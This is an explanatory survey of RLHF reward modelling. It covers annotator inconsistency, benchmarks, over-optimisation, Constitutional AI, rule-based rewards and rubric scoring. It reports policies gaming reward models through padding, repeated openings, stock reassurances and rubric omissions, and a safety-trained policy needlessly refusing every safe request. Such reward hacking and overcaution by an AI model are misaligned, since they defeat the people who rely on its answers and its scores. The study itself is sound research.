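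When this method learns only from comparisons, the researchers have to invent target scores that place the preferred answer a fixed distance above the rejected one. The position of the peaks therefore depends partly on this choice, much as the zero point of ordinary Bradley–Terry scores is set by convention.

### A reward model for each person

A range of scores shows that readers disagree, but not which reader would give which score. To predict that, a reward model needs information about the person. Movva and colleagues' regression gave each annotator a separate weight for their taste in formatting, but this barely improved predictions. Other methods learn a few typical users, called prototypes, and match each new person to them. Raj reports that one such model, P-GenRM, predicted PRISM ratings better than his method did, but needed extra computation for each prediction.

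Personal reward models need a lot of data from people who may not want to supply it. Suppose a new user picks the shorter explanation in 10 of 16 comparisons. The margin of error is about 25 points either way, so the user might strongly prefer short explanations or slightly prefer long ones. Narrowing the margin to 10 points would take about 100 comparisons for this trait alone. The median annotator supplied 19 comparisons in PRISM and 67 in Community Alignment. Prototypes reduce the number of comparisons needed by using data from similar people, but they help little if the user resembles none of the prototypes.

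Raj cites a 2026 benchmark by Ma and colleagues on which even the best reward models correctly predicted only 75.9 percent of individual users' preferences. He also cites a 2025 study by Rezk and colleagues, in which reward models that predicted personal choices better often failed to produce policies that suited those users better. The correlation between the reward models' ranking by prediction accuracy and their ranking by how well the resulting policies suited users was only 0.08 to 0.31.

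Even a perfect personal reward model would not always be welcome. If a pupil enjoys the campfire explanation, the model would learn to score it highly.

### Whether annotators had a preference at all

All of these remedies assume that each choice reflects a real preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) doubt this in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, drawing on decades of survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that when people answered the same political question months apart, their two answers were often barely related. Many of them apparently had no opinion and answered to be cooperative. Later psychologists found that people often form a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so a treatment appeals to them more when it is described as having a 90 percent survival rate than when it is described as having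 a 10 percent death rate.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same thing in PRISM. In 20 percent of 683 pairs of nearly identical items rated by the same person, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One annotator saw a chatbot reply to "Hello" with a standard greeting three times, and rated it 10, 50 and 100. The researchers examined 44 cases in which the prompt and answer were identical but the ratings were far apart. They judged that the annotator had no real preference in 25 of them and had constructed one on the spot in 14. For instance, someone rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and later 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive the second time.

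PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts are, compared prompts with the same meaning but different wording. The ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 percent of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

The inconsistent annotators also rated prompts as less harmful, by 13 points on average. Removing them changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that the inconsistency isn't random noise that averages out. Another possible explanation is that someone who rates most prompts near 100 has less room to vary than someone with moderate views. In that case, removing the inconsistent annotators would remove many of the moderate ones, and the verdicts would change because their ratings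 were no longer counted. The researchers don't claim that such filtering improves reward models, and say that this still needs testing.

Both datasets also consist of ratings on a 100-point scale. An annotator whose ratings of a greeting range from 10 to 100 might still choose consistently between a greeting and an insult. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one of two answers is clearly better, and see the problem in questions about values, neutrality and harm. One would expect people from different backgrounds to disagree on those questions, so it is hard to know how much of the disagreement in a dataset is real.

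### When disagreement is legitimate

*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) starts from the opposite concern, that researchers treat valid answers as errors. Asked when Malaysia became independent, one person may say 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and another may say 1963, when Malaya joined Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. Both answers are defensible, and a reward model that learns to prefer one date will train a policy to omit the other.

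The researchers asked 20 Malaysians to judge answers to 107 prompts based on local online discussions. Three people saw each prompt with three answers, marked each answer as acceptable or not, and gave a short reason. For 79 percent of the prompts, at least two answers were each acceptable to a majority. Keeping only the most widely accepted answer would discard the other answers that a majority found acceptable.

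That figure by itself can't show that the participants were applying coherent local standards. They accepted 65 percent of the answers overall, and if each judgement had been an independent draw with a 65 percent chance of "acceptable", about 80 percent of prompts would have had two or more majority-approved answers. The written reasons are better evidence, and Chua and colleagues quote some that reflect practical or cultural considerations behind an answer that would have lost.

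They didn't train a reward model, and one trained on comparisons wouldn't necessarily discard the runner-up. Two answers that people like about equally get similar scores, and a policy that must stay close to its starting point may keep producing both. The concern applies more to best-of-N, which picks the highest-scoring answer even when the difference is tiny.

Pooling people's judgements can still hide a real division. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians in which 73 percent of Malays wanted to keep privileges for Malays and indigenous groups, while 65 percent of respondents in East Malaysia wanted equal treatment. Overall, respondents split 49 to 48 percent. Bradley–Terry scores fitted to everyone's opinions would differ by only 0.02, which would suggest that nobody felt strongly about the issue, whereas scores fitted to the Malay respondents alone would differ by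 about 1.

Asking the same people the same question twice would help to separate disagreement between people from inconsistency in each person's own choices. If two annotators agree 73 percent of the time and each repeats their own earlier choices only 73 percent of the time, they may have no lasting difference at all. If each repeats their own choices 95 percent of the time, most of the disagreement is between people, and a reward model that predicts a range of scores or is fitted to one person has something to learn. HH-RLHF can't support this test because it doesn't record who made each choice. Community Alignment does, and it includes 2,582 prompts that were each judged by at least ten people. Showing some of those prompts to the same annotators again a few months later would be a fairly cheap way to start.

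## Does the judgement hold for answers unlike those compared?

A reward model that predicted its annotators perfectly would still have learned only from the answers they compared, which particular language models wrote for particular prompts. Developers then use the reward model on prompts that no annotator saw, and to train a policy whose answers change during training.

When only the prompts are new, a reward model errs in both directions. If its preference dataset covers astronomy but not French grammar, it will overrate some explanations of French verbs and underrate others, and the errors may partly cancel out. Training a policy against the reward model makes the overrated answers more common. Formenti and colleagues point out that this training therefore amplifies the errors instead of averaging over them.

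Picking the highest-scoring of several answers has a similar effect. Suppose the true quality of a policy's answers and the reward model's errors are unrelated, and both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, with the errors averaging zero. On average, the highest-scoring of 16 answers scores about 2.5 above the mean, but half of that lead is error rather than quality, because an overrated answer is more likely to come first.

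The easiest way to test a reward model is on comparisons held back from its own dataset, which come from the same prompts and language models as the rest. Benchmarks use different prompts and answers. A test that takes more work is to train a policy against the reward model and judge what the policy writes.

### What the benchmarks contain

The first widely used benchmark, *RewardBench* (2024), covers chat, reasoning and safety, but it no longer separates good reward models well. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a score of 93.6 for a model with 8 billion parameters, and *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes scores as close to saturation. Some reward models had also been trained on its prompts. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), the makers of the Skywork preference dataset removed 4,957 of its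 roughly 80,000 pairs that overlapped with the benchmark. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to give worse results when used to train a policy.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts, about 70 percent of them unpublished questions from real users. In five of its six parts, the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so random guessing would score 25 percent on average.

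- **Factuality:** the bad answers contain errors, and two language models had to agree on which answers were accurate.
- **Precise instructions:** the bad answers break a rule that a program can check, such as avoiding the letter u.
- **Mathematics:** the bad answers reach the wrong result.
- **Safety:** the bad answers comply with a request they should refuse.
- **Focus:** the bad answers respond to a slightly altered version of the prompt.
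- **Ties:** the question has several right answers, such as the colours of the rainbow. The reward model should score them all above the wrong ones without strongly favouring any of them.

None of these parts tests whether an explanation helps its reader.

Reward models score about 20 points lower here than on the first RewardBench, partly because they must rank the better answer above three rivals instead of one. An early Skywork model with 8 billion parameters fell from 93.1 to 73.1. A model that picks the better answer in 93.1 percent of single comparisons would rank it above all three rivals only 81 percent of the time if its errors were independent. The format would then account for about 12 of the 20 points, and for fewer if the errors tend to occur together.

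Skywork-V2-Llama-8B had the top score in Malik and colleagues' results, 84.1. Tables from autumn 2026 contain nothing higher, though they leave out the newest commercial models. The best scores are 78.2 in Wang and colleagues' table and 72.7 in *EnGRICH* (2026). On RM-Bench, which tests whether style sways a judge, *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists 96.0 for a version of the same Skywork model trained on 40 million pairs.

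A reward model that scores well on one benchmark may score poorly on another. QRM-Gemma-27B scores 76.7 on RewardBench 2, but in Wang and colleagues' table it scores only 52.3 and 53.4 on two tests of human preference where random guessing would score 50.

Reward models also have trouble with longer texts. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *DeepResearch RewardBench*, tested judges on research reports, mostly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens long, and paired reports of similar length so that length would not help. Skywork-V2-Llama-8B picked the better report in 68 percent of 160 pairs. Larger LLM judges picked it in 75 to 92 percent, and GPT-4.1 did best. The comparison may favour the LLM judges somewhat, because language models also scored the reports to decide which was better. People who had doctorates or were studying for them then removed the cases where they disagreed completely.

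Malik and colleagues also checked whether their benchmark predicts how useful a reward model is. When 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 answers to questions from standard tests, their average results correlated strongly with their benchmark scores (0.87). The scores were a poorer guide to how well a reward model trains a policy. Among 17 reward models, those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies, and some of the top scorers hardly improved the policy. These top scorers came from a different language model than the policy did, or had learned from different prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the training recipe of a leading reward model and apply it to their own policy and prompts, instead of downloading the model.

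### Looking for pairs on which reward models disagree

Any fixed benchmark will contain many pairs that all good reward models get right, and these reveal nothing about which model is better. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, search for the disputed pairs instead:

1. They take 1,000 prompts from existing tests, rewrite them so that the reward models are less likely to have seen them, and collect five answers to each from a pool of 20 language models.
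2. Ten reward models score every answer. The researchers rescale each model's scores to run from 0 to 1.
3. For every two reward models, they find the ten pairs of answers with the largest discrepancy.
4. An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4, picks the better answer in each pair. A reward model wins if it agrees with the judge and its rival doesn't.
5. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the wins into a ranking.

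If reward models A and B give the first answer scores a₁ and b₁ and the second a₂ and b₂, then

discrepancy = |(a₁ − a₂) − (b₁ − b₂)|

Suppose A scores the tilt explanation of the seasons 0.8 and the campfire explanation 0.3, while B scores them 0.4 and 0.7. A puts the tilt explanation ahead by 0.5 and B puts the campfire explanation ahead by 0.3, so the discrepancy is 0.8, which would probably place this pair among the ten. The competition takes 450 verdicts, whereas judging every pair of answers would take 10,000.

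The ranking differs greatly from that of RewardBench 2. The table leaves out two older models.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 score | Agreement with the judge on disputed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 75.8 | 91.6% |
| QRM-Gemma-27B | 76.7 | 74.8% |
| URM-Llama-8B | 73.9 | 49.9% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 66.5 | 48.3% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 73.1 | 44.1% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen-8B | 78.4 | 37.6% |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3B | 74.7 | 26.0% |
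| Skywork-V2-Llama-8B | 84.1 | 24.9% |

The leader on RewardBench 2 comes last. When it disagreed with another reward model about a pair, it matched the judge only 24.9 percent of the time. Only one model can match the judge in each disagreement, and the average across all ten models is about 50 percent, so the low score doesn't mean that the leader is usually wrong overall. Luo and colleagues conclude that fixed benchmarks may overestimate how robust it is.

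Another possible factor is that the judge favors detail more than some reward models do. In one example, both answers explain that lemmings don't follow each other off cliffs, and the judge preferred the more comprehensive one while a Skywork model preferred the shorter. On RM-Bench's hard pairs, where the worse answer has the more elaborate style, the winner's second release gets only 42.1 percent right, while the last-placed model gets 86.5 percent. So the competition may partly reward a preference that other researchers have worked to remove. People seem to share this preference, though. On a sample of 200 disputed pairs, the majority of three language researchers agreed with the judge 94.5 percent of the time.

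The rescaling may also matter. If a few extreme scores stretch one reward model's range, its other scores end up close together, and most large discrepancies will come from wide gaps between the other model's scores. This gives the other model an advantage, because it is tested where it is most confident.

Disputed pairs can also be used as training data. Luo and colleagues trained a reward model further on 4,500 of them and reported that its RewardBench 2 score rose from 56.8 to 59.9. But their scores for the benchmark's six parts after the further training average 58.0, so the gain is probably closer to one point than three.

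### When a higher score means a worse answer

A reward model's errors can eventually make a policy worse. Suppose annotators compared explanations containing up to two friendly analogies, like the campfire, and preferred the ones with more. The reward model learns to add a point for each analogy. But the true quality of an explanation with n analogies is 1.2n − 0.2n², so the first three help and later ones get in the way.

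| Friendly comparisons | Score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.0 |

A policy trained against these scores first goes from one comparison per explanation to two, and its explanations improve. They are best with three. The score keeps rising after that, so training continues, and with six comparisons the explanations are no better than they were with one. This happens even though the reward model was right about every pair that annotators saw. Researchers call this over-optimisation, and many shortcuts learned by a reward model can cause it.

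Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the first systematic measurements of the effect in 2022. Best-of-N can show it without any training. When Wang and colleagues had several reward models choose among up to 32 answers to questions with known solutions, some models' accuracy levelled off or fell as the number of answers grew.

### Measuring over-optimisation with a gold standard

Tracking a fall in true quality throughout training would take far too many human judgements, so researchers usually have a larger model judge instead and treat its verdicts as the truth. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) did this for short stories in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained a larger model with 32 billion parameters, the gold judge, on 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit, counting the story with more votes as the better one. On new pairs, it picked the story with more votes 79 percent of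 the time. They then trained smaller reward models on the gold judge's labels for other pairs of stories.

Each reward model trained a policy by choosing between two of the policy's latest stories. Every ten steps, the gold judge compared the policy's stories with others, and the researchers converted its verdicts into Elo ratings, the Bradley–Terry scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means ten wins for every loss.

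Learning from comparisons helped. When the policy and reward models had 4 billion parameters each, the policy peaked at 961 with a reward model that gave only verdicts, and at 476 with the same language model used as a judge without that training. When the judges wrote out their reasoning first, the policy peaked at 803 with training and 542 without.

With reasoning, the policy then got worse. Between steps 320 and 460, its rating by its own reward model rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. A gap that large means the gold judge would prefer the earlier version's stories 85 percent of the time. The policy trained with the untrained judge had a higher gold rating at step 460, 542 to 501, but a lower one ten steps earlier, 414 to 577. The fall from the peak is therefore much clearer than which policy was better at the end.

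Reward models that reasoned were more accurate on the human-written stories at every size, but policies trained with the verdict-only models peaked higher in seven of eight settings, by 126 points on average across all eight. Even within a single training run, a reasoning reward model that matched the gold judge on 79.2 percent of pairs trained a better policy than a later version that matched it on 82.3 percent.

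This doesn't show that reasoning is harmful, because the two kinds of reward model also differed in how they learned. The reasoning ones learned by trial and error and were rewarded only for right verdicts, which can leave bad reasons uncorrected. *EnGRICH* describes reward models that are also rewarded for covering points based on human critiques. A policy trained with one of them scored 21.4 on a test of difficult user requests, compared with 19.2 for a policy whose reward model had learned from verdicts alone. Its score for following instructions rose from 84.8 to 87.1, while the other policy's fell to 83.7, a milder case of what happened to the tutoring policy trained on educational scores.

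The gold standard used to evaluate reward models has the same weakness they do. Raychev and colleagues' judge was trained on stories written by people, then rated stories by policies that had changed over hundreds of training steps. In one setting, 94 percent of the stories from a highly rated policy opened with the same line. A judge that is given one pair at a time can't detect this repetition, though a person reading ten of the stories would notice it.

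Like the reward models that came out ahead, the gold judge gave verdicts without reasoning, and all of them came from the same family of language models. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns that a test becomes circular when the final judge belongs to the same family as the one that supplied the reward. Raychev and colleagues also asked a different, larger judge, which preferred the stories from the verdict-only side in 42 of 80 comparisons, close to an even split.

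### Limiting how far the policy drifts

The oldest remedy is the penalty for moving away from the starting point, which InstructGPT's training already included. The policy trains on

reward = score − β × log(new probability of the answer / original probability)

Malik and colleagues set β to 0.05 in their main runs. At that value, an answer loses half a point if training has made it 22,000 times more probable.

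A strong penalty also prevents real improvement. Raychev and colleagues varied β in a training method where it plays a similar role. At 0.1, the strictest setting, the policy's gold rating peaked at about 360 to 380, and at 0.002, the loosest, it reached about 1,120. These runs used a verdict-only reward model and lasted only about 260 steps, so they may have ended before the rating at the loosest setting would have started to fall. The right limit probably depends on the reward model and the length of training, and finding it requires a measure of quality other than the reward model's score. Malik and colleagues tried two penalty strengths, and the mismatched reward models did badly at both.

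### Measuring the reward model's uncertainty

Reward models trained on different data often agree on familiar answers and disagree on strange ones. Formenti and colleagues trained five on separate sets of prompts and sorted new comparisons by how much the models disagreed. The models' average judgement was right 92.0 percent of the time in the tenth of comparisons with the least disagreement and 59.4 percent of the time in the tenth with the most. Disagreement is a useful but far from perfect sign of error. When a comparison the models got wrong was paired with one they got right, the wrong one had more disagreement only 67 percent of the time.

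Five reward models that have all learned to favour long answers will all give a padded explanation a high score. Two 2024 studies that Formenti and colleagues cite are consistent with this. Coste and colleagues found that using a group of reward models helps against over-optimisation, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that it reduces the problem without eliminating it.

A single reward model that produces a range of scores can provide a similar warning. Wang and colleagues marked down answers with uncertain scores:

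adjusted score = average − 0.4 × standard deviation

Taking uncertainty into account when the reward model chose among 32 answers raised accuracy only from 57.6 to 57.8 percent. Letting the model abstain helped much more. On one test of helpfulness, accuracy rose from 80.8 to 88.1 percent when the 30 percent of comparisons with the most uncertainty were left out. So uncertainty seems more useful for deciding which answers a person should check than for choosing among them automatically.

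### Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes

Collecting new human comparisons of answers addresses the cause most directly. In the example of friendly comparisons, annotators who saw one explanation with three friendly comparisons and another with six would choose the one with three, and a reward model trained on that choice would stop adding a point for each. But people have to keep judging for as long as the policy keeps changing, so it matters which answers they see.

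Formenti and colleagues train two policies to find useful pairs of answers. The first writes an answer on which the five reward models should agree, whatever the alternative. The second reads that answer and writes an alternative to make them disagree as much as possible. After training, the reward models disagreed strongly and their average verdict was wrong on 9.6 percent of pairs, compared with 4.4 percent before. An annotator who checked only the high-disagreement pairs would find the reward models wrong in about 30 percent of them.

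However, the reward models got fewer pairs wrong overall, 19.4 percent after training compared with 34.3 percent before, so annotators with time to check every pair would have found more mistakes among the pairs from before training. A language model also decided which verdicts were wrong, and the researchers have not yet retrained the reward models on the pairs they found. A direct test would have people label these pairs and an equal number of ordinary answers from the changing policy, retrain one reward model on each set, and compare how far each could train a policy before people started to prefer the policy's earlier answers.

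## How are written rules turned into a reward, and can they be derived from comparisons?

If a reward model adds a point for every friendly analogy in an explanation, annotators can correct it by judging more explanations, or a developer could write a rule that three analogies are enough. Training needs a number for each answer, so something, usually a language model, has to apply the rule. Rules range from broad ones such as "be less harmful" to specific ones such as "names the tilt of Earth's axis", and broader rules leave more of the judging to the model.

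### Choosing between answers by a principle

*Constitutional AI* (2022), from Anthropic, kept the reward model but replaced some of the human annotators with a language model. People still compared answers for helpfulness. For harmlessness, the language model chose between answers according to a written principle.

In the first stage, a model answered prompts that people had designed to draw out harmful answers, criticised its own answers in light of a principle, and rewrote them. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the rewritten answers. In the second stage, that policy wrote two answers to each prompt. Another model read both answers and one of 16 principles, picked at random, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to each answer being better. Under one principle, the better answer was the one that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to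 give. The researchers combined the resulting 182,831 comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness.

The reward model then trained on the probabilities themselves. If the principle gave answer A a probability of t, the loss is

loss = −t × log P(A beats B) − (1 − t) × log P(B beats A)

and it is lowest when the reward model also predicts t. When the choosing model reasoned in writing first, its probabilities came out close to 0 or 1, and policies trained on them gave more extreme answers. Limiting every probability to between 40 and 60 percent worked better. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a target of 60 percent corresponds to a lead of 0.41, so these comparisons could teach the reward model which answer was better but never that one was far better.

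Crowdworkers judged the resulting policies significantly less harmful than policies trained only on human comparisons. Some of this advantage probably came from a change of instructions. The annotators whose comparisons trained the older reward model had simply picked the less harmful answer, which likely taught the model to favour evasive answers. The crowdworkers in the final test were told to prefer answers that explained the problem. Correcting the old data would have meant collecting it again, but the principles were easier to change. The researchers rewrote some of them to discourage accusatory answers, and the policy's tone seemed to improve. The policy could still be over-optimised. With too much training, it added stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to provocative prompts.

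*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) tested whether a single principle, to do what is best for humanity, could replace the list of principles. The resulting policy was about as harmless as one trained on principles aimed at particular harms. Such a broad principle contains almost no information about what is good for humanity, so the model must have learned most of that beforehand.

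In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, *Claude's Constitution* (2026). Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, describes a shift from rigid rules to reasoning from principles, though the document keeps some hard constraints, such as a ban on helping with biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, the company uses the document at several stages of training. Claude generates training data from it, including conversations where it might apply, answers that fit it, and rankings of possible answers. The rankings serve the same purpose as the choices between two answers did in 2022. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic also describes experiments that train a model on generated documents, including fiction and texts about who Claude is, which conveys a standard without a reward. OpenAI publishes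 a document comparable to Claude's constitution, called the Model Spec.

### Adding up small propositions

A principle like "choose the less harmful answer" is too vague for a company that has already decided which requests its chatbot should refuse and in what tone. Human annotators can also make poor choices when instructions are vague. In an OpenAI safety project, some favoured answers about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which is no use to people elsewhere.

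For that project, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, broke the company's policy into propositions, which are statements about an answer that are either true or false. Examples are that the answer contains a short apology, that it refuses, or that it criticises the user. A language model estimates the probability φ that each proposition is true, and the reward is

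total reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

The helpfulness score comes from an ordinary reward model that has learned nothing about safety. To find the weights w, the team had a language model write four answers to each prompt: one ideal, two flawed and one unacceptable. The written policy determines their order, so nobody has to judge them. Training then penalises the weights whenever a better answer fails to lead a worse one by at least 1:

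loss = max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse answer − total reward of the better answer)

Suppose a user asks for help with a crime. A polite refusal has a helpfulness score of 0.5, and a preachy one has 0.6. If refusing has a weight of 2 and criticising the user has a weight of −1, the totals are 2.5 and 1.6. The polite refusal leads by 0.9, which is 0.1 short of the required lead of 1, so the loss is 0.1 and training will slightly increase the penalty for criticising the user. Each type of request has only about 20 weights, so fitting them takes a few minutes on a laptop. The team labelled just 518 answers by hand and used them to improve the grading model's prompts.

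The grading model matters a great deal. The largest one judged the propositions correctly 93.6 percent of the time, and the smallest only 43.8 percent. Using the largest, Mu and colleagues compared three policies on requests that they had sorted by hand:

| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
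| With human safety comparisons | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The combined score treats an unsafe answer and a needless refusal as equally bad, which is why the policy with no safety data beat the one trained on human safety comparisons. On 790 unsafe requests from real users, the policy trained on human comparisons avoided unsafe content 99.8 percent of the time, while the one trained with rule-based rewards did so 96.0 percent of the time. A company that mostly wanted to avoid dangerous answers might still choose human comparisons.

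The first policy trained on the human data refused every safe request in the test. The annotators' instructions covered needless refusals, but the dataset contained too few low-ranked examples of them for the reward model to learn the rule. Mu and colleagues added the propositions directly to the reward partly to prevent rules from being lost in this way.

### Giving the reward model the rule to read

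The weights in a rule-based reward suit one policy document, but a reward model that reads the rules each time it judges could work with many. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained such a model, with 8 billion parameters, in *RewardAnything*. It later did well at judging tutors' replies after reading two sentences about good tutoring. The model takes a principle, a prompt and several answers, and writes out its reasoning before scoring and ranking the answers.

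The team wrote 200 principles, such as favouring plain language without jargon, and set 50 aside for testing. Language models wrote answers that followed each principle more or less closely, four large LLM judges ranked the answers, and the team kept the parts of the rankings on which most judges agreed. The model then learned by trial and error, with a larger penalty for swapping two answers of very different quality than for swapping two similar ones. It should rank the short tilt explanation first under a principle of brevity, but might prefer a longer, also correct explanation under a principle that favours illustrations. A conventional reward model would give each explanation the same score under either principle.

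Yu and colleagues tested models on RM-Bench's hard pairs, which measure resistance to elaborate style, and gave each model a principle that put factual accuracy ahead of length and presentation. RewardAnything got 84.4 percent right, compared with 74.4 percent for the language model it was built from and 52.6 percent for a conventional Skywork reward model, which wasn't trained to use principles. The principle describes exactly what the test measures, though, and a developer who doesn't know which shortcut a policy will exploit can't write a principle that targets it.

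On the 50 new principles, RewardAnything ordered 81.9 percent of pairs correctly, about the same as GPT-4.1's 82.5 percent. A version trained and tested without principles scored 67.4 percent. The correct orders came from LLM judges, including GPT-4.1, and two people checked each ranking. The test therefore measures whether a model interprets principles as other language models do, with some human supervision. Yu and colleagues also found that principles work better when they state clear priorities, and the same is presumably true of instructions to annotators.

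### Scoring an answer with a rubric

A rubric can be written for one prompt alone. An LLM judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k)

Here c is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a common pitfall. A rubric for explaining the seasons might apply those weights to four criteria. The table uses this rubric to score the tilt explanation, the campfire explanation and a single sentence: "Summer comes from Earth's tilt, not from being near the Sun, so Australia has summer in December."

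| Criterion | Weight | Tilt | Campfire | One sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives Earth's tilt as the cause | 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Avoids blaming distance from the Sun | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mentions that north and south have opposite seasons | 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Uses only words a ten-year-old knows | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Reward** | | **0.90** | **0.10** | **1.00** |

The tilt explanation gets 2.6 of the 2.9 available points, losing 0.3 because it uses the word "axis" without explaining it. The campfire explanation gets almost nothing, even though annotators might enjoy it. The single sentence gets full marks, even though it doesn't tell a pupil why a tilt should make anything warmer. The rubric's author forgot to require the part about direct sunlight. Adding that as a fifth criterion with a weight of 1.0 would reduce the sentence's reward to 0.74 and raise the tilt explanation's to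 0.92. A policy in training is likely to exploit such omissions, because short answers that meet every criterion are easy to write.

Unlike a Bradley–Terry score, a rubric score has a fixed zero and maximum, so a developer can use it to discard every answer below some standard. But scores for different prompts are comparable only if their rubrics are equally demanding.

### Why generic rubrics did worse

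Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics to train a 7-billion-parameter policy on about 20,000 medical questions and a similar number of science questions. Language models read a reference answer to each question and then wrote its rubric, which had 7.5 criteria on average. One question was about a patient with dangerously acidic blood, and an essential criterion was that the answer recommend about 150 units of sodium bicarbonate over the first four hours. GPT-4o mini then judged 16 of the policy's answers to each question.

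The best-performing variant replaced the weighted sum with a single rating from 1 to 10, which the judge gave after reading the whole rubric. Compared with using a judge that gave the same kind of rating without a rubric, this improved the policy's scores, in relative terms, by up to 31 percent on HealthBench, a medical test scored with doctors' rubrics, and by up to 7 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The GPQA-Diamond gain is probably the better guide to whether the policy learned something general, since training on rubrics gives a policy an obvious advantage on a test scored with rubrics.

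The team also tried a fixed rubric that scored every answer on four equally weighted criteria: correctness, completeness, concision and helpfulness. It did worse than the rubrics for individual questions. Gunjal and colleagues explain that generic criteria miss what a particular question requires and the mistakes people commonly make on it. For an explanation of the seasons, "Contains correct information" helps only a judge that can already identify the cause, whereas "Gives Earth's tilt as the cause" supplies it.

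For the same reason, the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of being specific, because the specific rubrics also passed on information from the reference answers. A separate experiment on 1,000 HealthBench questions helps to separate the two:

| What the judge had during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
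| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| A rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer or a rubric alone added about eight points, and a rubric based on a reference answer added twelve. So rubrics help even when they contain no outside knowledge, perhaps because they make the judge consider several things before rating. Rubrics also helped weak judges most. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the policy's score rose from 22.0 to 26.7 percent, and with GPT-4o mini it rose from 25.3 to 27.9.

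The details of the rubrics mattered less than one might expect. Removing the labels that mark criteria as essential or optional didn't hurt (38.8 percent without them, 37.2 with them), and removing the pitfalls made no difference. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the pitfalls didn't help because language models are bad at anticipating mistakes. Confusing wording may also have contributed. The pitfall for the bicarbonate question reads "Does not mention the risks" of overcorrection, which a judge could easily take as something a good answer should do.

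### Recovering principles from a preference dataset

Someone has to write all these rules, and people often recognise a good answer more easily than they can say what makes it good. Several researchers have therefore tried to work backwards from comparisons that already exist. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, look for a short list of principles with which a language model can reproduce as many of the annotators' choices as possible. Their method has five steps:

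1. A language model reads each pair of answers and the annotator's choice, and proposes principles that would explain it.
2. A clustering algorithm groups proposals with similar meanings.
3. One principle from each group goes forward.
4. For each principle and each pair, a language model decides which answer the principle favours, or whether it is irrelevant.
5. The researchers drop principles that rarely apply and rank the rest by the number of choices they predict correctly minus the number they get wrong.

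The ranking favours broad principles over accurate ones. A principle that applies to 40 pairs and gets 28 right has a net score of 16, while one that applies to 12 pairs and gets 11 right has a net score of 10.

In a test with invented data, the researchers made choices by known rules, such as preferring cats to dogs, and the recovered principles often closely matched those rules. With real human choices from a dataset called AlpacaEval, the principles didn't help, because GPT-4o already agreed with most people without them. The researchers then reversed every choice, so that the worse answer always won. GPT-4o alone agreed with 27 percent of these reversed choices. With principles recovered from 65 pairs, it agreed with 66 percent of choices it had not seen, so the method can evidently recover bad standards as readily as good ones.

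It also finds standards that few people would admit to using. One was to select the answer that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity", which applied to nearly all the pairs in Chatbot Arena and PRISM and predicted about 57 percent of the choices in each. A principle favouring numbered lists applied to fewer pairs but predicted 62 to 73 percent of the choices in them. These results agree with those of Movva and colleagues, who used a different method to find features that predict choices.

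### Recovering a rubric for each prompt

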